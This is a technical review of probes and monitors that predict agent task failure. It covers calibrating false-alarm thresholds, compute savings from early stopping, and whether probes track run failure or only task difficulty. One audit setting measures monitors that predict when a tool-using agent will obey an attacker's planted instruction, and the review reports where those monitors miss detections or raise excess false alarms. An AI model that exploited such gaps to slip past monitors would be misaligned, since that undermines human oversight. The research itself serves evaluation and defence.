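*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms on agents whose steps a second model scored for the likelihood of success. Its most naive rule stopped a run as soon as the estimated probability of success fell below the false-alarm rate the user would accept. With that rate set at 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the rule stopped 60% of the successful runs and detected 84% of the failures. Setting the threshold from each successful run's lowest score reduced false alarms to 12%, but detection fell to 36%.

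Their full method recovered most of the lost detection by changing the score as well. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one, and it sets a threshold on the maximum of that ratio. It detected 78% of the failures with a 31% false-alarm rate. Few operators would accept a rate near that, so the example is more useful for comparing the rules than as a guide to deployment. The method can use any score, including a probe's, but Sadhuka and colleagues did not test it with a probe.

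### How many successful runs does a threshold need?

A threshold that produces 5% false alarms on a small sample may produce 10% in use, because the sample by chance contained few high-scoring successful runs. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate will not exceed their chosen limit needs a minimum number of successful runs in the sample.

The safest threshold that a sample of m successful runs can supply is its highest score. Call the budget α, and imagine the score that exactly a share α of all successful runs exceed. The threshold is too low only if all m runs in the sample fall below that score. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability (1 − α)^m. To keep the risk of a bad threshold at or below δ, the operator needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, which gives

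m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For a 5% budget at 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05, so m must be at least 58.4, which rounds up to 59 runs. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) gave the formula for classifiers in general.

| False-alarm budget | Success recall | Successful runs needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
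| 10% | 90% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 2% | 98% | 149 |
| 1% | 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 2,995 |

Ruan and colleagues apply the same formula to a finished monitor, tested on held-out successful runs. With 114 such runs, the highest success recall they can guarantee is about 97.4%, which requires that the monitor stop none of them. This limit does not depend on the quality of the probe.

The runs also have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten runs. An agent that succeeds one time in ten needs about 590 runs to provide 59 successes. Weak agents therefore provide few successful runs for setting the threshold, even though most alarms on them would be right.

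With only 59 successful runs, the monitor may detect few failures, because the threshold is the highest score among those runs and one odd run can push it above the scores of most failures. A larger sample allows a lower threshold. If the threshold is the r-th highest of m scores, the true false-alarm rate varies from sample to sample according to a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, or is lower when scores are tied. Gao chooses the largest r for which the 95th percentile of this distribution is within the budget. With 100 successes and a 5% budget, that is the second-highest score. With 372, it is the twelfth-highest, so 11 of the successes, or 3%, lie above it. The 2-point gap between this rate and the budget is the margin needed to be 95% confident that the true rate is within the budget.

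A weaker guarantee needs less data. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes thresholds that control a risk with high probability from those that control it on average over many possible samples. A particular threshold of the second kind can easily exceed the budget. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this second kind for a monitor that reads the text of a run, setting thresholds from each successful run's maximum score with a 10% budget. Average false-alarm rates ranged from about 7% to 13% across four agent benchmarks and several warning periods. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the rate was above 10% for every warning period.

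### Gao's audit of four monitors

Gao tested whether probes with high AUROCs would make usable alarms. In each of four settings, Gao compared a monitor based on visible information, one based on hidden states and one that combined them. Gao set the thresholds on separate calibration data, using the rule above, and locked them before scoring the test data. In the table, "sound" means whatever should not trigger an alarm in that setting.

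| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Sound calibration units | Threshold for 5% budget | Threshold for 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a message concerns a high-stakes situation | 69 | Highest score | 3rd highest |
| LASR | Whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request | 372 | 12th highest | 28th highest |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will carry out an attacker's planted instruction | 100 | 2nd highest | 5th highest |
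| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | None | None |

Only ST-WebAgentBench concerns task failure. Before looking at results at these thresholds, Gao also set a requirement of 80% detection at both budgets. None of the monitors met it. Here are the results for the three settings in which Gao could set a threshold, with FA for the false-alarm rate on the test data:

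| Setting and monitor | AUROC | 5% budget: FA | 5% budget: detection | 10% budget: FA | 10% budget: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages, visible text | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| High-stakes messages, combined | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusals, visible text | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
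| AgentDojo, visible information | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| AgentDojo, hidden state at last token | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |

For high-stakes messages, the probe had an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64% at the 5% false-alarm budget. Its actual false-alarm rate was just 0.7%, far below that budget. With only 69 calibration messages, Gao had to use the highest score as the threshold. A larger sample would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detection.

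The same explanation doesn't account for the refusal monitor. It had 372 calibration requests, and when Gao set the threshold at a nominal 5% without the safety margin, the hidden-state probe's detection rate rose only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Many of the requests that the model went on to refuse had scores similar to those of requests it answered. Repeated requests don't explain the result either. Of the 969 test requests, 207 had also appeared in the training data, but the combined monitor still detected 70.7% of refusals among the other 762 at the 5% budget.

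At the 5% budget, adding hidden states to the visible text raised detection by 26 percentage points for high-stakes messages and by 11 for refusals, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. At the 10% budget, the gains were 8 and 4 points, and the 8-point gain could be due to chance. These gains are relative to Gao's own text monitors, and the one for high-stakes messages used only word patterns.

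### Zero of 38 cases

In AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, Qwen2.5-7B attempted each case ten times. Gao treated the ten attempts as one unit, to represent a system that may retry tasks. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor raised an alarm on any attempt in which the agent behaved safely, and as a detection if it raised one on any attempt in which the agent obeyed the attacker. Of the 82 cases, 31 counted as both.

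One probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. Of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker at least once, it detected none at the 5% budget and four at the 10% budget.

This contrast is a little unfair, because the AUROC compares single attempts while the detection rate counts cases. Each safe case contributes its most suspicious safe attempt to the calibration, which pushes the threshold up. The monitors Gao had chosen as the main ones had an AUROC of only about 0.80 between cases, which makes their poor detection less surprising. The monitor without hidden states did no better at the 5% budget, detecting two of the 38 cases and raising two false alarms.

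The detection rates depend heavily on the choice of unit. When Gao recalculated the thresholds using only the first attempt at each case, detection at the 5% budget was 36% for the visible-information monitor and 14% for the combined one. But only 14 cases with an obeyed instruction remained, and the combined monitor's detection at the 10% budget ranged from 0% to 96% depending on which of the ten attempts was used. The AgentDojo results are therefore weak evidence of how such a monitor would perform on an agent that attempts each task once.

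### When the threshold doesn't carry over

The more worrying AgentDojo result is the false-alarm rate at the 10% budget. The three main monitors raised false alarms on 14 or 15 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7% to 20.0%). The calibration data had given a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the hidden-state monitor's false-alarm rate. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be only about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed in some way that affected the scores. They used the same benchmark, agent and locked thresholds, but the user tasks were different, as they would be in deployment.

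False alarms can also be concentrated in one area, which an overall rate doesn't show. At the 5% budget, the visible-information monitor raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. Its false-alarm rate was 14.3% on those tasks, compared with 2.7% overall.

Monitors for harmful requests have the same problem. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of one collection of harmless chat messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another. To flag only 1% of the second collection, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the first. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful. Most ordinary messages are easier to classify, but an operator whose users often write about dangerous subjects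 could get far more false alarms than expected from calibration. Both studies tested monitors on requests rather than agents' runs, so the general problem carries over to failure monitors but the specific rates do not.

### The one test on task failure

In ST-WebAgentBench, an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B uses a browser to work in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records. The probe reads a hidden state before each browser action and predicts whether the task will fail. Its AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.850 for the monitor based on visible information. Combining the two gave 0.871, but the confidence interval for the gain over the visible-information monitor includes zero.

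Gao counted each task template as one unit because runs of the same template are not independent. Only 23 templates in the calibration data had a sound run, but a 10% false-alarm budget requires 29 and a 5% budget requires 59. The monitor therefore abstained and raised no alarms. Gao doesn't count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success, so the audit provides no usable false-alarm rate for the event a failure monitor is supposed to predict.

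Gao doesn't claim that hidden-state monitors fail in general, and the four settings are not a random sample of possible uses. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and both had less test data than Gao had required in advance. AgentDojo had 38 cases with an obeyed instruction instead of 40, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 templates with a sound run instead of 29. AgentDojo covered only one type of attack. Gao had also seen earlier results for the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks before analysing them. The audit didn't measure how much harm false alarms do or whether acting on an alarm helps.

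Ruan and colleagues report how often a task-failure monitor stops runs that would have succeeded, when it can stop a run at any of the first six turns. In 24 combinations of model, environment and target, the average success recall was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. At a target of 90%, the monitor therefore stopped roughly 8% to 12% of the runs that would have succeeded. These are averages over 20 random divisions of the data, and a single division could miss the target by more. The test tasks were new to the probes but came from the same benchmark as the calibration tasks. The same was true on AgentDojo, where the false-alarm rate was nearly twice the budget.

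## How much computation does stopping failing runs early save?

Ruan and colleagues report that, in the best case, a hidden-state monitor cut the number of tokens an agent generated by 60.2%, while about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded still finished. The saving was 24.7% in the worst of their six main tests, and as low as 4.3% in an extra test in another environment. They got these figures by replaying recorded runs. Replaying works well for a monitor that only stops runs, because stopping a run doesn't change anything that happened earlier, so a researcher can cut the recording at the alarm and count the tokens after that point.

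### The experiment

Ruan and colleagues also recorded 800 runs by each of the same three models in TextCraft, a text game in which the agent must craft a target item by following multi-step recipes. Each model attempted 100 tasks eight times. A TextCraft run could last up to 20 turns, and a WebShop run up to 10.

The monitor checks a run after each of its first six turns. Ruan and colleagues call each check a gate and the series of six a cascade.

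How early the probes can detect failure varies a lot between pairings of model and environment, so the title *Doomed from the Start* fits some pairings better than others. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the AUROC was already 0.86 at turn 1. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, it was only 0.59 at turn 1 but reached 0.90 by turn 3. The probe for Llama on WebShop was also of little use in the first two turns. All of these figures are pooled.

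Waiting for a better score reduces the possible savings. More than a third of the runs end within two turns, so a later gate can't save anything on those, and failing runs that continue have fewer tokens left to save. But a later gate also can't wrongly stop successful runs that have already finished.

### Choosing six thresholds together

The operator first chooses a target for success recall, such as 90%. The algorithm then divides the permitted losses among the six gates.

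The algorithm first gives each gate its own recall requirement. Ruan and colleagues, like Gao, test whether a threshold meets the requirement using the Clopper–Pearson bound, a 95%-confidence lower bound on the gate's true recall. With 100 successful calibration runs, letting 99 through gives a bound of 95.3% and letting 98 through gives 93.8%, so a gate with a 95% requirement can stop only one of the 100 runs. The algorithm picks the lowest threshold that meets the requirement, because a lower threshold stops more failures.

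Next, the algorithm tries all 6⁶ = 46,656 ways of giving each of the six gates a requirement of 85%, 90%, 95%, 98%, 99% or 100%, where 100% switches a gate off. For each combination, it sets the thresholds on the calibration runs and applies all six gates to a second set of runs, the validation set. It records how many successful runs pass every gate and how many tokens the monitor saves.

Many of these combinations are the same in practice. A gate stops nothing when the calibration set has too few successful runs. The set has only 160 runs, some of which fail, so it never has enough successes for a 99% requirement and almost never enough for 98%. Both settings therefore have much the same effect as switching the gate off.

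The algorithm then discards every combination whose success recall on the validation set is less than two percentage points above the target. It picks the remaining combination that saves the most tokens. If none remains, the monitor never stops a run.

The two-point margin is there because the best of 46,656 combinations will look good partly by luck. Ruan and colleagues checked its effect for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, using 20 random divisions of the data. At a 95% target, success recall on the test runs fell short in 10 of the 20 divisions without the margin and in one with it. At a 90% target, recall still fell short in four divisions with the margin. The margin reduces the saving by about one point at a 90% target and about ten points at 95%.

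The published savings rely on this margin alone, not on the guarantee from held-out runs described earlier.

### An example with two gates

Suppose the validation set contains 100 runs that succeed after four turns and 100 that fail after ten, and every turn takes 100 tokens. The runs use 140,000 tokens in total. The gates come after turns 1 and 3. The target is to let 90% of successful runs finish, and the margin raises that to at least 92 of the 100.

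| Setting | Stopped at turn 1 | Stopped at turn 3 | Successes that finish | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate at turn 1 only | 8 successes, 40 failures | none | 92 | 27% |
| Both gates, higher threshold at turn 1 | 3 successes, 25 failures | 5 successes, 45 failures | 92 | 40% |
| Both gates, lower threshold at turn 1 | 8 successes, 40 failures | 5 successes, 35 failures | 87 | 45% |

The last setting saves the most, but it stops too many successes, so the algorithm rejects it. The other two lose eight successes each, and the one with both gates saves more. Stopping a failing run at turn 1 saves 900 tokens, compared with 700 at turn 3. But the later score separates failures from successes better in this example, so making most of the stops at the second gate saves more overall.

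The chosen setting saves 25 × 900 + 45 × 700 = 54,000 tokens on failing runs. It also "saves" 3 × 300 + 5 × 100 = 1,400 tokens on the eight runs it wrongly stops, which would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues count savings this way too.

### What the six gates saved

The table gives the share of generated tokens saved, averaged over 20 random divisions of the data. The last column is calculated from the cascade's savings, as explained below.

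| Environment and model | Cascade, 90% target | Best single gate, 90% target | Cascade, 95% target | Best single gate, 95% target | Reduction in tokens per success, 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 40.1% | 45.0% | 25.8% | 56% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 27% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 29.9% | 26.8% | 14.3% | 41% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 8.0% | 29% |
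| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 2.8% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 16% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 8.3% | 41.5% | 3.8% | 50% |

An operator would have only one division of the data and could do much better or worse than these averages. The standard deviation across divisions was 6 to 12 points at the 90% target and 7 to 16 points at the 95% target.

At the 90% target, the cascade saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the single gate, even though the algorithm picked the best turn and recall requirement for the single gate. One reason is that the Clopper–Pearson rule is conservative. When Ruan and colleagues put a single gate with a 95% requirement at turn 1 on TextCraft, it let through 96.6% to 97.7% of the successful runs, so it stopped fewer of them than the requirement allowed. Another reason is that the cascade's six gates give it six chances to detect a failing run.

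Giving all six gates the same requirement worked badly, saving at most 8.3% of computation on TextCraft and nothing on WebShop. The comparison probably understates what this approach can save, because the list of possible requirements was short. If six gates at 95% stop too many runs that would have succeeded, the next stricter setting switches nearly all of the gates off.

Tokens saved is a flattering measure, since wrongly stopping a success adds to it. A monitor that prevented a random 10% of runs from starting would save about 10% of the tokens and lose 10% of the successes, which is no gain at all. If s is the share of tokens saved and ρ is the success recall, the monitor multiplies the number of tokens per finished success by

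(1 − s) / ρ.

This ratio is below 1 only if s is greater than 1 − ρ. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft at the 90% target, it is 0.398 / 0.90 = 0.44, a reduction of 56%. All six pairings still show a reduction, although for Llama on WebShop it is only 16%. At the 95% target, the reductions range from 9% to 42%, and each is smaller than at 90%. The looser target uses less computation per success, but an operator who can't repeat a lost task may prefer the stricter one.

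An inconsistency in the paper casts doubt on the savings at strict targets. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft with a 97% target, the saving is 31.6% in the main results but 15.5% in a later robustness test with the same kind of score. Ruan and colleagues say these are separate evaluations with different random divisions, but that doesn't explain the gap. Each figure is an average over 20 divisions with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so two such averages should rarely differ by more than about 9 points.

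### The same gates without hidden states

To find out how much the hidden states contribute, Ruan and colleagues replaced them with five numbers that anyone using the model through a suitable interface could obtain. These were the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action, the same average over earlier turns, the number of tokens generated, the length of the text so far, and the number of earlier replies containing words such as "error" or "invalid". They kept the rest of the algorithm the same.

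In one pairing, with a 95% target, the monitor that used only these numbers saved 9.9% of the tokens, and the monitor that used only hidden states saved 41.6%. The visible features were little better than chance at turn 1 and became useful around turns 3 and 4. Combining them with the hidden states brought no further gain. (The savings in the table above come from the combined version.)

This is good evidence that hidden states are more useful than a few simple counts, but not that they beat a monitor that reads the transcript. You couldn't tell from the five numbers that an $85 product breaks a $50 limit. The numbers also contain almost no information about which task the agent is attempting, while a hidden state contains a great deal, so part of the probe's advantage could come from recognising the kinds of task that tend to fail.

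### A weaker result in a simulated household

The savings were much smaller in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Ruan and colleagues recorded 477 runs per model on 120 tasks. Qwen-2.5-7B succeeded in 250 runs and Qwen3-1.7B in 106. The researchers left out Llama because it succeeded too rarely to calibrate a monitor. Even on an easier selection of tasks, it solved only 10 of 68.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the cascade saved 19.7% of tokens at a 90% target and 10.7% at 95%. It also lost some successes, so tokens per success fell by only about 10% and 5%, respectively. For Qwen3-1.7B, it saved 4.3% of tokens at the 90% target but lost 4.0% of successes, so tokens per success hardly changed.

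On ALFWorld, the Qwen3-1.7B monitor rarely stopped a run that would have succeeded. This fits Ruan and colleagues' view of ALFWorld as a stress test in which the method preserves success recall when the signal is weak. But for Qwen-2.5-7B, average success recall was slightly below all four targets they tried. For example, it was 89.1% for a target of 90% and 90.0% for a target of 92%.

Besides a weak signal, having too few successful runs in the calibration set may also have limited the savings with Qwen3-1.7B. If the set again held 20% of the runs, it contained only about 21 successes. A gate with a 90% requirement needs 29, so only gates with the loosest requirement, 85%, could have stopped any runs.

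### Saving energy on a laptop

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026) tests early stopping without hidden states for agents that run on a user's own computer, where a failed run drains the battery. In its tests, a failed coding run lasted about nine minutes and used about 3,000 milliwatt-hours, or 3% of a large laptop battery.

AgentStop checks each run once, after a fixed step. For each step so far, it uses the ten lowest probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it generated, the number of tokens, and their overlap with the previous step's tokens. A large overlap suggests that the agent is repeating itself. A set of decision trees predicts from these features whether the run will succeed. The model has already computed the probabilities, so the monitor uses almost no extra energy.

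Pham and colleagues measured energy use on an Apple M1 Max laptop. When Qwen3-30B-A3B answered questions that required several web documents, stopping at step 5 cut wasted energy by more than 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successes. When a coding version of the model worked on SWE-Bench Verified, stopping at the same step cut wasted energy by 18% to 19%. The AUROC was only 0.6 to 0.7. For Qwen3-1.7B, AgentStop did no better than chance on the web questions, while the hidden-state probe for the same model reached an AUROC of 0.90 on WebShop, but the tasks are too different for this to show that hidden states are better.

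False alarms also affect the two savings figures differently. Pham and colleagues count as waste the energy used by failed runs and by runs that would have succeeded if the monitor had not stopped them. A false alarm therefore adds to their waste figure, but it adds to the savings in Ruan and colleagues' token count. On one set of web questions, Pham and colleagues found that stopping too many runs at steps 4 and 5 made the reduction in waste smaller.

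The coding agent could take up to 100 steps, but no run that went beyond step 60 succeeded. An operator could therefore save the energy used after step 60 by lowering the limit. Pham and colleagues left those later steps out because including them would have inflated the savings.

Ruan and colleagues count tokens up to the full limit of 10 or 20 turns and don't compare their cascade with a lower limit, so it isn't clear how much of the saving requires a probe. A lower limit can also stop runs that would have succeeded. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) calculates that stopping coding agents at the 75th percentile of their usual run length would save 13% to 21% of the cost but reduce the success rate by 8 to 16 percentage points. If the agent could submit its unfinished patch at the limit, the success rate would fall by at most 4.3 points.

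### From tokens to time and money

Ruan and colleagues counted only generated tokens, not time or money, but an agent usually reads much more than it writes. Pham and colleagues' coding runs averaged 22,700 input tokens and 7,400 output tokens, and the runs on harder web questions had about ten times as much input as output. Servers also process many runs together, so stopping one saves money only if the operator uses the freed capacity for something else.

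*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) directly measured costs in money for a coding agent with a monitor that reads text. The researchers trained small language models to predict failure from the agent's last three actions and their results. They then calculated the cost per solved task, accounting for the cost of the monitor and for the runs it stopped that would have succeeded.

| Benchmark and agent | Change in cost per solved task | Successes that finished |
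|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks), GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% |

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 306 of 425 tasks without a monitor, and the monitor stopped only 5% of its failures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the monitor never stopped a run, so the checks used computation without saving any. On SWE-bench Pro, the monitor achieved the 24.2% reduction but lost more than a quarter of the solved tasks. The monitor and the tasks differ from those of Ruan and colleagues, but these results are a reason not to expect savings of 50% or 60% with stronger agents.

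The savings also may not carry over to new types of task. Ruan and colleagues suggest recalibrating on a small labelled sample when the tasks change, but they didn't test this.

They also did not test the benefit of reusing the saved tokens, though they suggest using them for further attempts at the same tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does something similar for coding agents, using a separate monitor that restarts the runs it stops. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that it used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens at a 5% false-alarm rate. In their own replays with a fixed token budget, though, they solved more tasks by choosing better which ones to attempt than by stopping runs.

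## Does the probe recognise a failing run or only a hard task?

A probe can reach a high AUROC by scoring every run of a hard task high and every run of an easy task low, even if it can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two repairs to the web framework Django, taken from SWE-bench Verified. One agent attempted each repair ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor that ignored the run and used only the task's failure rate would score every attempt at the first task 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

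The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 pairs to compare:

| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Result | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 81 | Failure scores higher | 81 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 | Success scores higher | 0 |

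The AUROC is 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Within either task every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50.

With a threshold of 0.5, this predictor would stop all ten attempts at django-10973 and none at django-10914. Its detection rate would be 90% and its false-alarm rate 10%, but its only effect would be to make the operator give up on django-10973, which the agent can solve about one time in ten.

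### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Pooled AUROC uses all pairs of a failed and a successful run. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same model attempted the same task, so a predictor that gives every attempt at a task the same score gets exactly 0.50. Tasks that the model always or never solves contribute no such pairs. If w is the share of all pairs that come from the same model and task, then

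pooled AUROC = w × (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) × (AUROC of the remaining pairs).

In the Django example, w is 0.18, and the remaining pairs have an AUROC of 81/82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

With more tasks, w becomes tiny. If an agent attempted 500 equally hard tasks ten times each, w would be about 1/500, and tasks with only one outcome reduce it further. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculated w for four large collections of recorded runs:

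| Collection | Agent's model | Runs | Tasks | Model–task combinations with both outcomes | Same-task share of pairs (w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten fields) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.009% |
| Latent Programming Horizons (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |

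More than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks, different models or both. If a probe improved from chance to perfect on the same-task pairs in the last collection, and nothing else changed, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

A probe that scores well on new tasks hasn't just memorised particular tasks, but it may still have learned what hard tasks have in common. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), for example, predicts whether a model's written solution will be correct. After the first 20% of the solution, the AUROC was 0.77 to 0.88 across three model sizes, on questions absent from training. But the models answered each question only three times, and for most questions the three answers were all right or all wrong, so the data can't show whether the predictor can tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question.

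Task difficulty could account for most published results. On the SWE-agent runs, scoring each run by the failure rate of the other attempts at its task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945, though an operator wouldn't have those outcomes for a new task. A predictor that used only the text of the bug report and the name of the repository got 0.598 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark's own labels for difficulty and field gave 0.826, more than the 0.73 to 0.75 from predictors that used the transcript. These figures don't show how much of a particular probe's AUROC comes from difficulty. Measuring that requires comparing runs of the same task.

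### The test on hidden states

Few collections of agent runs have both repeated attempts at the same task and a model whose hidden states are available. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the runs from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, in which Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted each SWE-bench Verified task up to ten times. They trained linear probes on hidden states from four layers, taken at the agent's last token after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and tested the probes on new tasks.

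Within tasks, the probes were close to chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, only one combination of turn and layer was distinguishable from chance, a Qwen probe with an AUROC of 0.551.

On the pooled Laguna runs, a predictor that used only length (the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe. Its pooled AUROC was 0.071 higher than the probe's after one turn, 0.093 after three, 0.055 after five and 0.029 after ten. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, about chance. All runs at a checkpoint have had the same number of turns, so the predictor could distinguish them only by token count. After one turn, that count presumably depends mostly on the length of the bug report.

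The probing method itself worked. When the researchers added a feature that contained the outcome, the probe's AUROC was 1.000, and with random noise or shuffled labels it was near 0.50. Probes could also recover the length of the run (R² up to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit) and the repository (AUROC up to 1.00) from the hidden states.

A result near chance could still conceal a small effect. The standard error for Laguna was 0.0193, based on 142 tasks with both outcomes. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true AUROC would have to be at least

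0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore consider a within-task AUROC above about 0.554 unlikely, but 0.53 would be compatible with their data.

There are stronger reasons for caution. The gap between pooled and within-task AUROC for Laguna was 0.107, which implies a pooled AUROC of only about 0.62. The probes were therefore weak even on pooled tasks, so the study doesn't show a strong pooled result disappearing within tasks. The Laguna test also excluded runs longer than 16,000 tokens to save memory, while the median run in the full collection had about 36,000, so it may provide little evidence about long runs. It also stopped at turn 10, although the median SWE-bench Verified run had 55 turns for Laguna and 39 for Qwen.

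The tasks and models also differ from those of Ruan and colleagues, whose probe for Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft had a pooled AUROC of 0.86 after one turn. They attribute this early signal to the activations, but only a within-task AUROC could show whether the signal reflects a failing run or a hard task. They recorded several attempts at each task, so they could calculate this AUROC without running the agents again.

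### A strong probe that fails within problems

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) starts from a strong pooled result, though for models solving maths problems without tools. David (2025) had reported an AUROC of 0.84 for a probe that predicted success from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning. Bulut rebuilt this probe using a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 problems by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model.

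The rebuilt probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Bulut also tested how well it separated successes from failures on the same problem, using the 22 problems that had enough of both. These problems contained 94% of the failures. The within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and the probe was also indistinguishable from chance at nine later points, up to 512 tokens into the reasoning. On the pooled test set, the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave an AUROC of 0.981, so the probe wasn't an especially good measure of difficulty either.

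The pooled AUROC fell to about 0.55 by token 32, although the set of runs had barely changed. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden state at the latest token contains information about the problem at first but gradually loses it as the model writes. A monitor with this pattern would appear most accurate at the start, when it has the least evidence about the run.

We should expect little run-level evidence at that point, because a hidden state depends only on the text that the model has processed. Until two attempts at a task differ by at least one token, their hidden states are the same (apart from rounding), and no probe can distinguish them. A probe at the end of the prompt therefore has a within-task AUROC of exactly 0.50. After four tokens, many attempts probably still contain much the same words.

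Bulut also found some evidence about individual attempts. In a check added after the planned analysis, he subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training:

h′ = h − (average of h over all attempts at the problem).

With most of what the attempts have in common removed, the probe has to learn from their differences. On new problems, its within-problem AUROC was 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32 and 0.52 to 0.54 later. When each problem had its own probe, the probes for three of the 22 problems had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 from the start. In two of these problems, the failed attempts were only a quarter to a sixth as long as the successful ones, because the model had answered without reasoning. Such failures are rare, and a monitor that counted tokens might also catch them.

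Bulut recovered the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, which could have obscured a weak signal. The compressed model's most likely next token matched the recorded one about 91% of the time. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern without this problem. It sampled 32 solutions per question from four open models on three sets of maths and logic questions, and read the hidden states 15% of the way through each solution. The average AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72 across questions, depending on the set, and 0.51 to 0.55 within questions.

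### When evidence about the run appears

He and colleagues got much better results later in the solution, using a probe trained for the comparison that matters. Instead of labelling each hidden state "correct" or "incorrect", they paired a successful and a failed solution to the same question at a similar stage. With h⁺ as the hidden state from the successful solution, h⁻ as that from the failed one and s as the probe's score for success, training minimises

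−Σ log sigmoid(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)) + λ‖w‖².

A feature that is the same for every attempt at a question cancels out in the difference, so the probe can't reduce this loss by detecting difficulty. On new questions, the within-question AUROC in the last stage ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 across the twelve combinations of model and question set.

The training method explains only part of that. The last stage ends just before the model states its conclusion, when it has often already written the answer. An ordinary probe on the hidden state right before the answer, trained on single solutions, scored between 0.48 and 0.92 within questions. It came close to the paired probe in several cases and beat it in one. Hidden states can therefore contain strong evidence about a particular attempt, but much of it appears when little computation is left to save.

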